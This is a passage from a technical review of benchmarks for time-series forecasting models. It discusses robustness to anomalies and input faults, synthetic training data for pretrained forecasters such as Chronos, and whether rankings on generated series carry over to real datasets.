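Tan and colleagues tested the effect of anomalies by adding isolated spikes, longer pulses, level shifts or changes of slope to five trends and cycles with weak noise. They changed only the first 80% of each series and left the test data clean, so the experiment measures how well models learn from contaminated data but not how they react to a spike or break during use.

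| Model | No anomalies | Spikes on 1% of steps | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeKAN | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| N-BEATS | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| PaiFilter | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| TimesNet | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| DLinear | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| TSMixer | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| N-HiTS | 0.041 | 0.217 | 0.343 | 0.416 |

TimeKAN and N-BEATS appear to improve as the spike rate rises, probably because the errors are divided by the variance of the training data. If spikes on 10% of the steps have twice the signal's standard deviation, they raise that variance by 40%, which makes every scaled error 29% smaller even if the forecasts are no better. Models can still be compared fairly at the same spike rate, and the increases in error for TSMixer and N-HiTS are, if anything, understated.

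DLinear's error halves with a few spikes and then nearly triples. N-HiTS scores 42.4 with three pulses and 3.9 with five. Such jumps suggest that chance in training has a large effect on the results.

As expected, level shifts barely affected most models, because every shift occurs before the test period. Almost all test windows contain only the new level, so they don't require a model to disregard older values.

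A better test would change only the disturbance. In many generators, switching on an anomaly also changes the random numbers for the rest of the series, so the comparison mixes the effect of the anomaly with that of a different series. The library by Sprangers and colleagues avoids this by giving each series one random seed for the underlying values and separate seeds for breaks, anomalies and missing data. It assigns all of these seeds even when a disturbance is switched off, so an experimenter can compare forecasts of the same series with and without a break. The experimenter still has to check the size of the disturbance, because spikes are ten units high by default, which is very large for a series with variance 1 and negligible for one with values in the thousands.

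### Five types of noise

Janssen and colleagues compared white noise with four other types:

- **Brownian noise** is a random walk.
- **Impulse noise** consists of narrow spikes at random times.
- **Trend noise** is white noise multiplied by the current value of the trend.
- **Seasonal noise** is white noise multiplied by the current value of the cycle.

S-Mamba, iTransformer, RLinear and Autoformer were trained on the noisy series, and their error was measured against the clean signal. When signal and noise had equal variance, Brownian noise was the most harmful type for all four models.

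The way they measured the error explains at least part of this. With white noise, the best forecast of the observed series is also the best available forecast of the clean signal. Brownian noise is itself predictable, because its latest level persists. Suppose a series has 35,040 steps and noise makes up half its variance. A model that separated signal and noise perfectly and continued both would have an error over 96 steps of only about 0.004 against the future observations, but around 0.5 against the clean signal, because its forecast correctly includes the level of the noise. The models learned from noisy targets, so training favoured this behaviour. Three of the four also use instance normalisation, which carries the window's level into the forecast.

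Whether Brownian noise should count as an error depends on the application. If the noise comes from a drifting sensor, the user wants the clean signal, but if demand itself follows a random walk, the user wants the observed values and the forecaster should follow the walk.

Janssen and colleagues also report that S-Mamba is more sensitive to trend noise and iTransformer to seasonal noise. They attribute this to the difference between state-space models and attention. But they showed each model's results on the waveform it forecasts best, which was the sawtooth for S-Mamba and the sine for iTransformer. Seasonal noise is proportional to the waveform, so the noise also differed between the two models. Running both models on both waveforms would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the waveform.

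RLinear's error hardly fell once the noise was weak, so noise wasn't its main problem.

Tan and colleagues tried noise with much heavier tails than a Gaussian. For two of these distributions, Lévy noise with parameters 1.2 and 1.8, the variance is infinite and so is the expected squared error of any forecast. The measured MSE therefore depends mostly on a few huge values in the test data. With parameter 1.2, seven of the fifteen models score between 0.0099 and 0.0101, so this test barely distinguishes them. The mean absolute error, which Tan and colleagues also report, is more informative here.

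### Faults in the input

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, damaged the input at the time of the forecast instead of the training data. They used six real datasets, an input window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96. Each model forecasts the same window once with and once without a fault, and both forecasts are compared with the original future values. The team tested 21 models on four types of fault at five levels of severity:

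- **Shock:** a spike, burst or temporary shift whose timing is also distorted.
- **Broken links:** related channels respond to a common event with the wrong delay, strength or sign.
- **Regime change:** the trend, cycle and noise change towards the end of the window, and blocks of values go missing around the change.
- **Cascade:** one sensor drifts or gets stuck, and its error spreads to other channels after a delay.

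They placed most faults in a part of the window that matters for the forecast, such as the part whose removal most changed a reference model's forecast. The table shows average errors for nine models and the median increase in error for each type of fault.

| Model | MSE without faults | MSE with faults | Shock | Broken links | Regime change | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
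| GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| TCN | 0.87 | 7.4 | 0% | 0% | 900% | 57% |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 21.6 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| Autoformer | 0.82 | 24.2 | 4% | 0% | 6,600% | 388% |
| DLinear | 0.56 | 66.9 | 7% | 1% | 25,400% | 1,800% |
| iTransformer | 0.53 | 83.2 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| Last value | 1.24 | 129.5 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.52 | 162.7 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |

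Shocks and broken links hardly changed the ranking of the models. The rank correlation between errors with and without faults was 0.93 for shocks and 0.95 for broken links, but only 0.03 for regime changes and 0.06 for cascades. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean data doesn't predict robustness, and that the most accurate models tend to be the most fragile.

The size of the regime changes matters for this conclusion. For the last-value forecast, an increase of 27,400% means an error of about 340. This forecast repeats the last input value, so that value must be roughly 18 standard deviations from the true future values. A simple check of the input would catch most such windows before they reached any model.

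The original future is also a questionable target for a regime change. If a power grid enters emergency operation, its future load follows the new regime, so this test wrongly penalises a model that recognises the new trend and continues it. The original future is a sensible target for a faulty sensor, because the system itself carries on as before.

A model that always forecast the training mean would have been perfectly robust by these measures, with an increase of 0% for every fault. Limited sensitivity to the input may also explain why LSTM and GRU do so well. Zhao and colleagues credit their hidden states with diluting the fault. Every number in the hidden state of a standard LSTM or GRU lies between −1 and 1, so the forecast has a fixed maximum however extreme the input is. In contrast, a linear model's forecast grows in proportion to the input, and instance normalisation passes an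 extreme level straight to the output.

The overall robustness ranking is less informative than the individual columns because it uses the median increase over all types of fault, and half of these types have almost no effect. The last-value forecast ranks fourth out of 21, although only the three pretrained models have a higher average error with faults.

### Opposite verdicts on the same model

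Many of the extreme results in these studies come from how a model handles level and scale. TSMixer is among the best at finding links between variables but by far the worst on a random walk. These results depend on separate parts of its design, so adding instance normalisation would probably fix its random walk forecasts without preventing it from combining channels.

Results conflict most for Autoformer. In SynTSBench it is one of the weakest models on trends, random processes and clean cycles. But Janssen and colleagues found it robust to white, trend and seasonal noise on sawtooth waves, and in *TS-Fault* its average error with faults is less than a third of iTransformer's. Autoformer may make little use of the details of its input. That would explain why it only matches the mean forecast on ARMA(1,1), and it would also limit the errors caused by incorrect input.

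A forecaster can be robust to faults in its training data but not to faults in its input. N-BEATS learned well from training data with spikes on 10% of the steps, yet its average error rose from 0.45 to 21.6 when the faults were in the input. Users who expect occasional bad values in old records can rely on the first result, but those whose sensors may fail during operation need to test how the model handles faulty input.

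## Pretrained forecasters tested on generated data

In most of the experiments so far, each model trained on one part of the generated data and forecast another. Pretrained forecasters don't need this training, but their training data usually include series from generators much like those in the testbeds. A good score on generated data can therefore mean that a model forecasts well in general, or just that the test resembles its training data.

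### How KernelSynth makes training data

The best-known generator of this kind is KernelSynth, which Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Chronos*. Lloyd and colleagues' system searches for a combination of kernels that explains a given series. KernelSynth does the reverse:

1. Draw a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely.
2. Draw that many kernels from a fixed bank. The same kernel can come up more than once.
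3. Join them from left to right, choosing addition or multiplication at random each time.
4. Draw a series of 1,024 steps from a GP with mean zero and the resulting kernel.

Suppose the draws are a 24-step periodic kernel, a squared exponential and a linear kernel, in that order. Multiplying the first two and then adding the third gives a daily cycle that slowly changes shape around a straight line. Adding the first two and then multiplying by the third gives a fixed cycle and a slow drift that both grow over time.

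The bank contains 31 kernels:

| Kernel | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| White noise | 0.1 and 1 | 2 |
| Linear | Constant term of 0, 1 or 10 | 3 |
| Squared exponential | Length scale of 0.1, 1 or 10 | 3 |
| Rational quadratic | α of 0.1, 1 or 10 | 3 |
| Periodic | 19 periods from 4 to 730 steps, including 7, 12, 24, 168 and 365 | 19 |

If all 31 kernels are equally likely, 87% of the series have at least one periodic kernel in their formula. Slightly fewer have a visible cycle, because multiplying any kernel by white noise gives white noise. The bank has no Matérn kernel, so all its components except white noise are smooth. The paper gives no unit for the length scales, but they are probably fractions of the series' length, which would make 0.1 about 100 steps. If the unit were steps, a length scale of 0.1 would turn the squared exponential into another white-noise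 kernel.

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on 90% real data and 10% KernelSynth data. Much of the real data consists of weighted averages of two or three real series. When they varied the proportion, about 10% generated data gave the most consistent improvement, and larger shares tended to make forecasts worse. A version trained only on KernelSynth data still beat several of the baselines on real datasets.

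They also tested Chronos on generated series. It continued straight lines and sums of sine waves accurately but had trouble with exponential growth. They attribute this to a lack of such series in the training data. The output range is also an obstacle, because Chronos picks each forecast from 4,094 fixed values that reach up to 15 times the average absolute value of the input. With an input of 512 steps, a series that grows by 1.3% per step passes this limit within the 64-step horizon.

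AutoARIMA was more accurate than Chronos on autoregressive processes that use one or two past values, but less accurate on those that use three or four.

### Generated data in other training sets

Other developers use generated data even more heavily, according to the review by Sprangers and colleagues. In TimesFM's training, generated data has a weight of 20% and includes ARMA processes, seasonal patterns, trends and steps. Chronos-2, a later model that accepts several variables, learned to combine them from generated data alone. TempoPFN trains only on generated series, from 14 generators that include GPs, stochastic differential equations and audio synthesis. SarSim0 generates series by adding seasonal ARIMA series together, and its developers trained models on about a billion generated series. Those models beat AutoARIMA and several recent pretrained forecasters on GIFT-Eval.

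The best pretrained forecasters are hard to rank at the end of 2026, as the frequent changes of first place on *LiveHouse-TS* show. In October, *HART* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented a model with 36 million parameters and a relative error of 0.710 on GIFT-Eval, where TiRex scores 0.716 and repeating the last season scores 1. At long horizons, the model scores 0.752, and Toto 2.0 scores 0.754 with about 28 times as many parameters.

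A generated signal can reveal differences between models that such averages hide. Lin and colleagues plotted forecasts of one signal. The oscillations in the forecasts from TiRex and another recurrent network faded over the horizon, but those in a transformer's forecast didn't. They suggest that a recurrent network loses information about the past while it updates its memory through a long stretch of empty placeholders for the future. They tested this explanation only on the other recurrent network, and the evidence is consistent with it but doesn't prove it.

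### When the test resembles the training data

KernelSynth's bank includes the families of all five GP-TimeSet kernels, as well as the period of 24 steps. Out of a million KernelSynth series, about 200 should have exactly the formula "24-step periodic kernel times squared exponential with length scale 1". GP-TimeSet's periodic kernel has a smaller length scale than the one in the bank, but it equals the product of four copies of that kernel. KernelSynth could generate this product, but a million series would probably not contain it.

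A good score on GP-TimeSet would therefore show that Chronos can interpolate within a family of processes from its training data. This still takes some skill, because the model has to infer the kernel from the window, but it is little evidence of how well Chronos forecasts other kinds of process. The overlap between test and training data also makes comparisons between pretrained models uneven, since a GP testbed probably favours Chronos and an ARMA testbed TimesFM. SynTSBench, on which Tan and colleagues tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeMoE without further training, has a similar overlap in its straight lines and cycles.

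The most direct remedy is to hold back some combinations of kernels. A developer could train a model on sums of cycles and drifts but never on products, and then test it on products. Only people who control the training data can do this. In two experiments, researchers left out whole generators instead and measured the effect on real data. Sprangers and colleagues found that leaving out GPs raised the error of two small models by about 1%. Leaving out the stochastic differential equations raised TempoPFN's error by 26%.

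Anyone can test a released model on parameters that its generator doesn't use. For example, KernelSynth's kernel bank includes a period of 24 steps but not 23. Series with these two periods are almost equally predictable if they have the same kernel and noise, so a much larger error at 23 would show that the model has learned particular periods instead of a general way to measure them. Real training data could also cause this gap, because 24-hour cycles are common.

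A third option is to use processes outside the GP family, such as series that switch rules at random times, reset at a threshold or follow chaotic equations. Many familiar processes are GPs, including ARMA processes with Gaussian shocks.

### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on a testbed called SimpleTimeBench. It has 28 processes, for which a good forecast is usually obvious:

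| Group | Processes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 4 | Constant, linear, staircase, exponential |
| Fixed cycles | 6 | Sine, sawtooth, square wave |
| Changing cycles | 3 | Growing sine, damped sine, changing frequency |
| White noise | 9 | Normal, Poisson, Cauchy |
| Dependent random series | 6 | Random walk, piecewise constant, impulses |

Each process has 1,024 series of 256 steps. The models receive the first 208 steps and forecast the last 48.

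On trends and cycles, Chronos-2's forecasts erred towards the historical mean 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%. Unbiased forecasts would do so 50% of the time. Ghoroghchian and colleagues conclude that the models hedge towards the mean. However, these percentages don't measure the size of the errors. On straight lines, Chronos-2 errs towards the mean 98% of the time, but its average error is only 1% of that of a forecast that always predicts the mean.

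The bias matters much more for exponential growth. Chronos-2's error there is 37% of the last-value forecast's, and the true series changes 1.9 times as much per step as Chronos-2's forecast. Chronos-2 does slightly worse than the mean forecast on a wave whose frequency keeps changing.

Underestimating exponential growth can be reasonable for a model that has to forecast many kinds of series. A series that has grown exponentially for 208 steps may keep doing so or level off. If the training data contain both cases, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error lies between them. The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series alone, its percentage error on them fell by more than half. Input scaling therefore doesn't prevent the model from forecasting such growth.

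### Leading indicators

SimpleTimeBench also tests whether a model can use a second series. In one version, the second series is unrelated to the target but comes from the same process. In another, it's a copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead, so a model could forecast the target with zero error by repeating the copy's last 48 values.

The table shows the mean absolute error on random walks, divided by that of the last-value forecast.

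| Model | Target alone | With unrelated series | With leading copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Moirai | 1.07 | 4.75 | 5.06 |
| Toto | 1.09 | 4.63 | 4.96 |

Chronos-2 barely uses the leading copy, including on normally distributed white noise, where its error stays equal to that of the mean forecast.

The scores of Moirai and Toto are harder to interpret. A mix-up in the evaluation seems more likely to explain them than the claim by Ghoroghchian and colleagues that an unrelated series can harm forecasts. If the evaluation compared each forecast with the wrong random walk from the same set, and all the walks start at the same level and have steps of the same size, the expected ratio would be about 4.5, close to the 4.63 and 4.75 in the table. The mix-up would also explain why two different models have such similar scores, and why neither gets worse on normal white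 noise, where one series' forecast is as good as another's. So only Chronos-2's scores are good evidence about leading indicators.

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on leading copies of the 15 random processes reduced its error from 1.02 to 0.77 on random walks and from 1.00 to 0.72 on normal white noise. Its design therefore allows it to use a leading indicator, although the error was still far from zero. The validation error was still falling when training stopped.

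Fine-tuning on all 28 processes at once, with and without second series, reduced relative errors by a median of less than 2%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture can't learn so many simple patterns together, but one training run with one learning rate isn't enough to establish this. The combined task is also harder than copying, because the model first has to determine whether the second series leads the target or is unrelated to it.

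They then tested on two real series, starting with the flow of the Delaware River at Trenton. Water takes about 14 hours to get there from Montague, roughly 100 miles upstream, so they forecast 14 hours ahead with and without the upstream flow as an input. DLinear was trained on the river's data, while Chronos-2 was not.

| Error | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with upstream flow | DLinear | DLinear with upstream flow |
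|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled absolute error | 7.16 | 6.74 | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| Percentage error | 6.05 | 5.88 | 7.16 | 6.07 |
| MSE (millions) | 8.99 | 8.05 | 12.8 | 6.05 |

DLinear gains far more from the upstream flow than Chronos-2 does, but which model is more accurate depends on the measure. Their scaled errors are almost equal, and Chronos-2 has the lower percentage error. DLinear's MSE is 25% lower, probably because it follows the flood peaks better and squared errors give these more weight. The test period is only about five weeks, so a few peaks could decide the result.

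In the other test, both models received the price of Nvidia shares 16 days ahead. This cut DLinear's scaled error from 11.29 to 4.29 but Chronos-2's only from 10.56 to 9.90. Even DLinear didn't learn to copy the price exactly, although a linear model can represent that rule.

There may be a simple workaround for Chronos-2, because it also accepts variables whose future values are known, such as holidays. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied an exact copy of the target this way, its forecasts were nearly perfect. A user who knows that the upstream gauge leads by 14 hours could shift that series forward by 14 hours and supply it the same way. Ghoroghchian and colleagues didn't try this on the river data, where the link is less exact.

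### Varying one parameter at a time

SimpleTimeBench shows which patterns cause problems for forecasters, but not at which settings the problems start. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) changed one parameter of a generator at a time and kept the random noise the same. It tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six processes, with six parameter values each and 50 draws of the noise. Inputs and forecasts were 200 steps long. The tests checked whether a property of the input, such as its wavelength, reappeared in the forecast, and did not measure forecast errors.

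This is a questionable standard for random processes, because the best forecast usually doesn't look like the series. For their random walks with a drift of up to 0.05 per step and steps of standard deviation 1, they recommend Chronos-2 because its forecasts reproduce the drift of the input, while those of TimesFM-2.5 shrink it towards zero. But a drift estimated from 200 such steps has a standard error of 0.07, which is more than the largest true drift. At every setting they tried, a forecast that assumed no drift would have a lower expected error than one that continued the estimated drift, so TimesFM-2.5 is probably closer to the optimum here.

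Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, and advise against using either on first-order autoregressive series. Their evidence is that the forecasts quickly flatten near zero and that the correlation between neighbouring forecast values is too high. For most of their settings, a flat forecast is correct, because the influence of the last value fades within a few steps. Once a forecast is almost flat, its correlation depends on tiny fluctuations that hardly affect the error. The same problem affects their test on fractional Brownian motion, a rough random process whose best forecast is smooth. Comparing the input with random paths drawn from a model's predicted distribution would be fairer.

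The method suits the deterministic patterns better. Both models preserved the wavelength of a slightly noisy sine wave at every setting from 5 to 100 steps. However, the measurement is coarse for slow waves, and over 200 steps it can't distinguish wavelengths between roughly 80 and 133 steps from one another.

Both models had more trouble with a series that rises by 1 per step for a fixed number of steps, falls for the same number, then repeats. TimesFM-2.5 began to lose the pattern when each phase lasted 25 steps, and Chronos-2 at 50. Jander and colleagues note that long phases leave few turning points in the input. This can't be the whole explanation, because a series with 50-step phases repeats every 100 steps, and both models continued a sine wave of that length. KernelSynth's periodic kernels produce rounded waves, so sharp corners may be rare in the generated part of Chronos-2's training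 data.

In the last process, values climb to a threshold and drop back to zero. Chronos-2 reproduced this pattern better than TimesFM-2.5 at high thresholds. Under the printed formula, though, the series climbs by about 0.24 per step and reaches only 48 after 200 steps, so it could not reach the three highest thresholds of 50, 75 and 100. The reported results include inputs with peaks near 75 and 100, so the experiment must have used values other than those printed.

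### A generated training set without daily cycles

Sprangers and colleagues use their library, SynForecast, to apply the same idea to disturbances. They generated monthly series of 144 values, added a single shift of three standard deviations at different points, and forecast the last 18 values with and without the shift.

N-HiTS, which received only 18 past values, was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but strongly affected by those inside it. AutoETS, a classical method that fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy wherever the shift was, but far less than the others when it came six months before the forecast. Repeating the last year's values lost accuracy only if the shift fell within that year. Since the underlying series were identical, the differences come from how each method uses the past.

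The library can also generate training data. Sprangers and colleagues trained N-HiTS and LightGBM, which combines decision trees, on about 1,000 generated series per frequency and tested both on real series from the M4 forecasting competition. All five researchers work for Nixtla, the forecasting software company that develops SynForecast, but their results don't especially favor using it this way. A classical method had the lowest error in nine of ten combinations of frequency and history length.

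Generated data helped when real data were scarce. With the shortest histories of daily, monthly and quarterly series, N-HiTS trained only on generated series had an error 26 to 34% lower than the same network trained for 300 steps on the M4 series. With full histories, training only on generated series gave an error 7 to 17% higher at all frequencies except hourly. The advantage disappeared somewhere between 84 and 317 observations per series, depending on the frequency.

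At the shortest histories of those three frequencies, fine-tuning the pretrained network on the real series for 300 steps raised the error by 26 to 45% compared with leaving the network unchanged.

On hourly series, training on generated data failed at every history length. N-HiTS had 2.4 times the error of a forecast that repeats the last day when the history had 96 values, and 5.4 times with the full history. Sprangers and colleagues found two causes of the failure.

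One problem was that the pipeline scaled the network's input, which was always the last 48 values, with the mean and standard deviation of the entire history. A longer history therefore changed the input even though the window was the same. Scaling each window separately stopped the ratio from growing, but it was still about 2.

The other cause was the training data. Few of the generators were periodic, though all of those that were had the correct period of 24. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median strength of the daily cycle was 0.03 in the generated series and 0.92 in the M4 series. Sprangers and colleagues then added daily and weekly cycles to most of the generated series and left everything else the same, which raised the median to 0.60. The table shows the forecast errors divided by the error of a forecast that repeats the last day.

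| Model and training data | 96 values | 240 values | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-HiTS, original | 2.34 | 2.72 | 5.38 |
| N-HiTS, with cycles | 1.34 | 1.44 | 2.01 |
| N-HiTS, window scaling, original | 2.17 | 2.07 | 1.91 |
| N-HiTS, window scaling, with cycles | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| LightGBM, original | 3.17 | 3.46 | 6.37 |
| LightGBM, with cycles | 1.49 | 1.61 | 2.49 |

With the original scaling, the cycles cut the error by 43 to 63% across both models and all history lengths. This is direct evidence that how well a pretrained model forecasts a pattern depends on how often the pattern occurs in its training data. Even one of the easiest patterns was too rare in that data for the models to learn properly.

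A forecast that repeats the last day still beats every version in the table. N-HiTS has fewer than 200,000 parameters here, about 1/700 as many as Chronos-2, and its two days of input are enough to copy a daily cycle but not a weekly one. A larger model with a longer input window might learn more from the same generated data.

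## What results on generated series say about real data

The networks that Sprangers and colleagues trained failed on real hourly data because their generated training series had almost no daily cycles. Generated test data can have similar gaps. If a generator leaves out something that matters in a real series, the model that does best on the generated data may do badly on the real one.

### What Gaussian processes leave out

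Extreme values are very rare in GP data. A Gaussian variable is more than five standard deviations from its mean about once in 1.7 million observations, or once in 200 years of hourly data. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance produces such a value about once in 300 observations, or every 13 days. Daily share returns are closer to this t-distribution than to a Gaussian.

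Heavy tails may not change rankings much when the noise is weak. Tan and colleagues compared t-distributed noise with moderate tails (ten degrees of freedom) and with heavy tails (three). For 13 of their 15 models, the error differs by less than 11% between the two. DLinear's error is 41% higher with heavy tails, and N-HiTS's is 34% lower.

GPs also have no volatility that depends on past values. In the formula for the optimal GP forecast, the conditional variance doesn't contain the values in the window, so the forecast is equally uncertain after a calm day and a turbulent one. Compare this with a series that has mean zero and the conditional variance

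$$\text{Var}(x_t \mid \text{past}) = 0.5 + 0.5\,x_{t-1}^2.$$

In this series, the variance of the next value depends on the current value. It is 0.5 after a value of 0 and 5 after a value of 3. The overall variance is 1 and neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so a GP with the same covariances is white noise. The best point forecast is zero for both series, so a comparison by MSE is unlikely to reveal the difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs a range of likely values.

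Calendar effects are missing from the generated series because the usual GP kernels repeat after a fixed number of steps, whereas Easter moves and months differ in length. A GP could include these effects through its mean function.

A GP can only partly represent the effects of outside causes. Two of its channels can be correlated, but the expected value of one given the other is always a linear function of it. Electricity demand rises in both very cold and very hot weather, and a jointly Gaussian model of temperature and demand can't reproduce that pattern.

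### A stationary GP looks the same backwards

Many real series behave differently forward and backward in time. A river, for example, rises within hours of a storm and then falls for days. A stationary GP with a single channel can't have this asymmetry, because reversing it leaves its distribution unchanged. Its mean and covariances determine the whole distribution, and reversal changes neither, since the mean is constant and the covariances depend only on the distance between two times. *Is climate change time reversible?* (2022) traces this result for ARMA processes with Gaussian shocks to a 1975 paper by Weiss.

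A single draw from a reversible process can rise slowly and fall suddenly, but the same series in reverse order is equally likely. Changes over a fixed number of steps are therefore symmetric around zero if the process is reversible, which gives a simple check for real data. A sawtooth that rises by 1 for nine steps and then drops by 9 fails this check, because 90% of its one-step changes are +1 and 10% are −9.

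This property can hide an advantage of nonlinear models. Suppose a level falls by 10% every hour, and in a random 5% of hours a burst then adds 1. Levels h hours apart have a correlation of 0.9^h, the same as for a Matérn GP with ν = 1/2 and a length scale of 9.5 hours. Reversing the series in time gives slow rises of 11% an hour and sudden falls. The correlations stay the same, and so does the best linear forecast for the next hour, which is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the current level.

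When the reversed series is at 0.5, the linear forecast is 0.50, but the next value is certain to be 0.56 because every fall starts from a level of at least 1. A nonlinear model could learn this rule and make no error whenever the level is below 1, which is most of the time. On a GP with the same correlations, it couldn't beat the linear forecast. The linear forecast is also the best possible one for the original series, which has sudden rises and slow falls, so nonlinear models don't always forecast irreversible data better than linear ones.

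*Linear and nonlinear time series analysis*, a study of the black hole candidate Cygnus X-1, treats irreversibility as a sign that a signal consists of asymmetric bursts.

A Gaussian process with several channels can behave differently forward and backward in time. For example, if channel 2 follows channel 1 by six hours, it leads by six hours when the series is reversed. *Mathematical Formalism for Isothermal Linear Irreversibility* links reversibility to a symmetric covariance matrix. Mixtures of independent latent series like those of Taga and colleagues always have such a matrix.

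### Comparing rankings on GP-TimeSet and real data

Hankemeier and Schilling also trained their models on real datasets, so their tables can show whether a ranking on GP data also holds on real data. The table below ranks 15 models by MSE at 96 steps, leaving out VCFormer, which has no scores on the real datasets. These ranks and the correlations that follow are calculated from the published scores.

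| Model | Combined kernel | ETTm2 | ETTh1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleNet | 1 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| DLinear | 2 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| WaveMask | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| TimeFlex | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Crossformer | 5 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| TiDE | 6 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| PatchTST | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| NLinear | 8 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| RLinear | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| WaveNet | 10 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| iTransformer | 11 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
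| SparseTSF | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| TimeMixer | 13 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Autoformer | 14 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| FEDformer | 15 | 6 | 13 | 12 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For 15 models, the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 6S/3,360, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Between the combined kernel and ETTm2, S is 228, which gives a correlation of 0.59. Between the combined kernel and Weather, S is 600, which gives −0.07. CycleNet alone contributes 169 of the 600, because it ranks first on the generated data and 14th on Weather.

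These figures are rough because they come from so few models. The 95% ranges would be about 0.10 to 0.85 for ETTm2 and −0.57 to 0.47 for Weather if the models were independent, but they aren't. WaveMask, for example, is DLinear with extra training series.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other kernels and for pairs of real datasets.

| Ranking taken from | ETTm2 | ETTh1 | Weather |
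|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Squared exp. | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Locally periodic | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Rational quadratic | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Combined | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| ETTm2 | – | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| ETTh1 | 0.39 | – | 0.54 |
| Weather | 0.00 | 0.54 | – |

The ranking of forecasters on one real dataset predicts the ranking on another no better than rankings on generated series do. For every kernel, the ranking on the generated series matches the ETTm2 ranking about as well as the ETTh1 ranking does, or better, and the Weather ranking doesn't help predict the ETTm2 ranking.

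Some of the agreement between results on generated and real data comes from models that are weak almost everywhere. Without WaveNet, Autoformer and FEDformer, the correlation between results on the combined kernel and on ETTh1 drops from 0.55 to 0.27, although the correlation with ETTm2 stays at 0.64. The correlation with Weather falls to −0.66, so the order of the remaining twelve models is largely reversed on that dataset.

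Normalisation probably explains much of this reversal. Hankemeier and Schilling list PatchTST, NLinear, RLinear, iTransformer, SparseTSF and TimeMixer as models that adjust each window for its level or scale. These six rank between 7th and 13th on the combined kernel but between 2nd and 8th on Weather. The three simplest linear models follow the same pattern: DLinear has a large lead over NLinear and RLinear on the combined kernel, but on Weather its MSE is 0.112 and theirs is 0.075. The level of the weather data probably drifts, so adjusting for it helps.

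Rankings on a real dataset can also differ between studies. Tan and colleagues tested five of the same models on ETTm2, also with a window of 96 steps. Four of the models rank in the same order in both studies, from best to worst: TimeMixer, PatchTST, iTransformer and Autoformer. But DLinear, the fifth, comes first in one study and last in the other. The studies used different horizons and probably different test periods.

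### Rankings on more realistic simulations

Tan and colleagues compared each model's average error on 16 simulations of data such as retail sales and electricity consumption with its average error on eight real datasets. They report a "remarkably strong correlation" and note that TexFilter, TimeMixer and PaiFilter take the first three places in the same order on both the simulated and the real data.

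For the 13 models in that comparison, the rank correlation between the two averages is 0.85. The correlation between the simulations and any single real dataset is lower, ranging from 0.41 for Exchange to 0.79 for Electricity, with a median of 0.57. Averaging over eight datasets removes much of each one's peculiarities, but a user usually has only one dataset. The order of the top three models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring models differ by less than 2% and Tan and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

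These simulations mix trends, cycles and noise, so the result is better evidence for testing on realistic mixtures than for testing properties in isolation. DLinear had the lowest error on seven of the ten clean periodic signals but ranked tenth of 13 on the real data.

A high rank correlation can also mislead. *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (2019) compared rankings of prediction methods on real series and on series from several generators. A simple autoregressive generator had a nearly perfect rank correlation even though its samples were poor. They contained so little randomness that all methods were about equally accurate on them, so the ranking meant very little.

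### Testing trends on both kinds of data

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, used generated series to explain a result on real ones. Each generated series is the sum of a trend, a fixed seasonal pattern and noise, with twelve draws at each of three noise levels. Cherif forecast 24 steps ahead and divided the slope of the forecast by the true slope. The ratio is 1 when the forecast follows the trend fully and 0 when the forecast is flat.

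| Method | Linear trend | Trend that levels off | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (exponential smoothing with a trend) | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Theta (another classical method) | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt underestimates all three trends. Cherif argues that this should improve forecasts when a trend is weak and unlikely to last, and worsen them when it is strong.

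The real data consist of 36 series from 19 datasets, with forecasts from eight starting points in each. Cherif measured trend strength by splitting each series into trend, seasonality and remainder:

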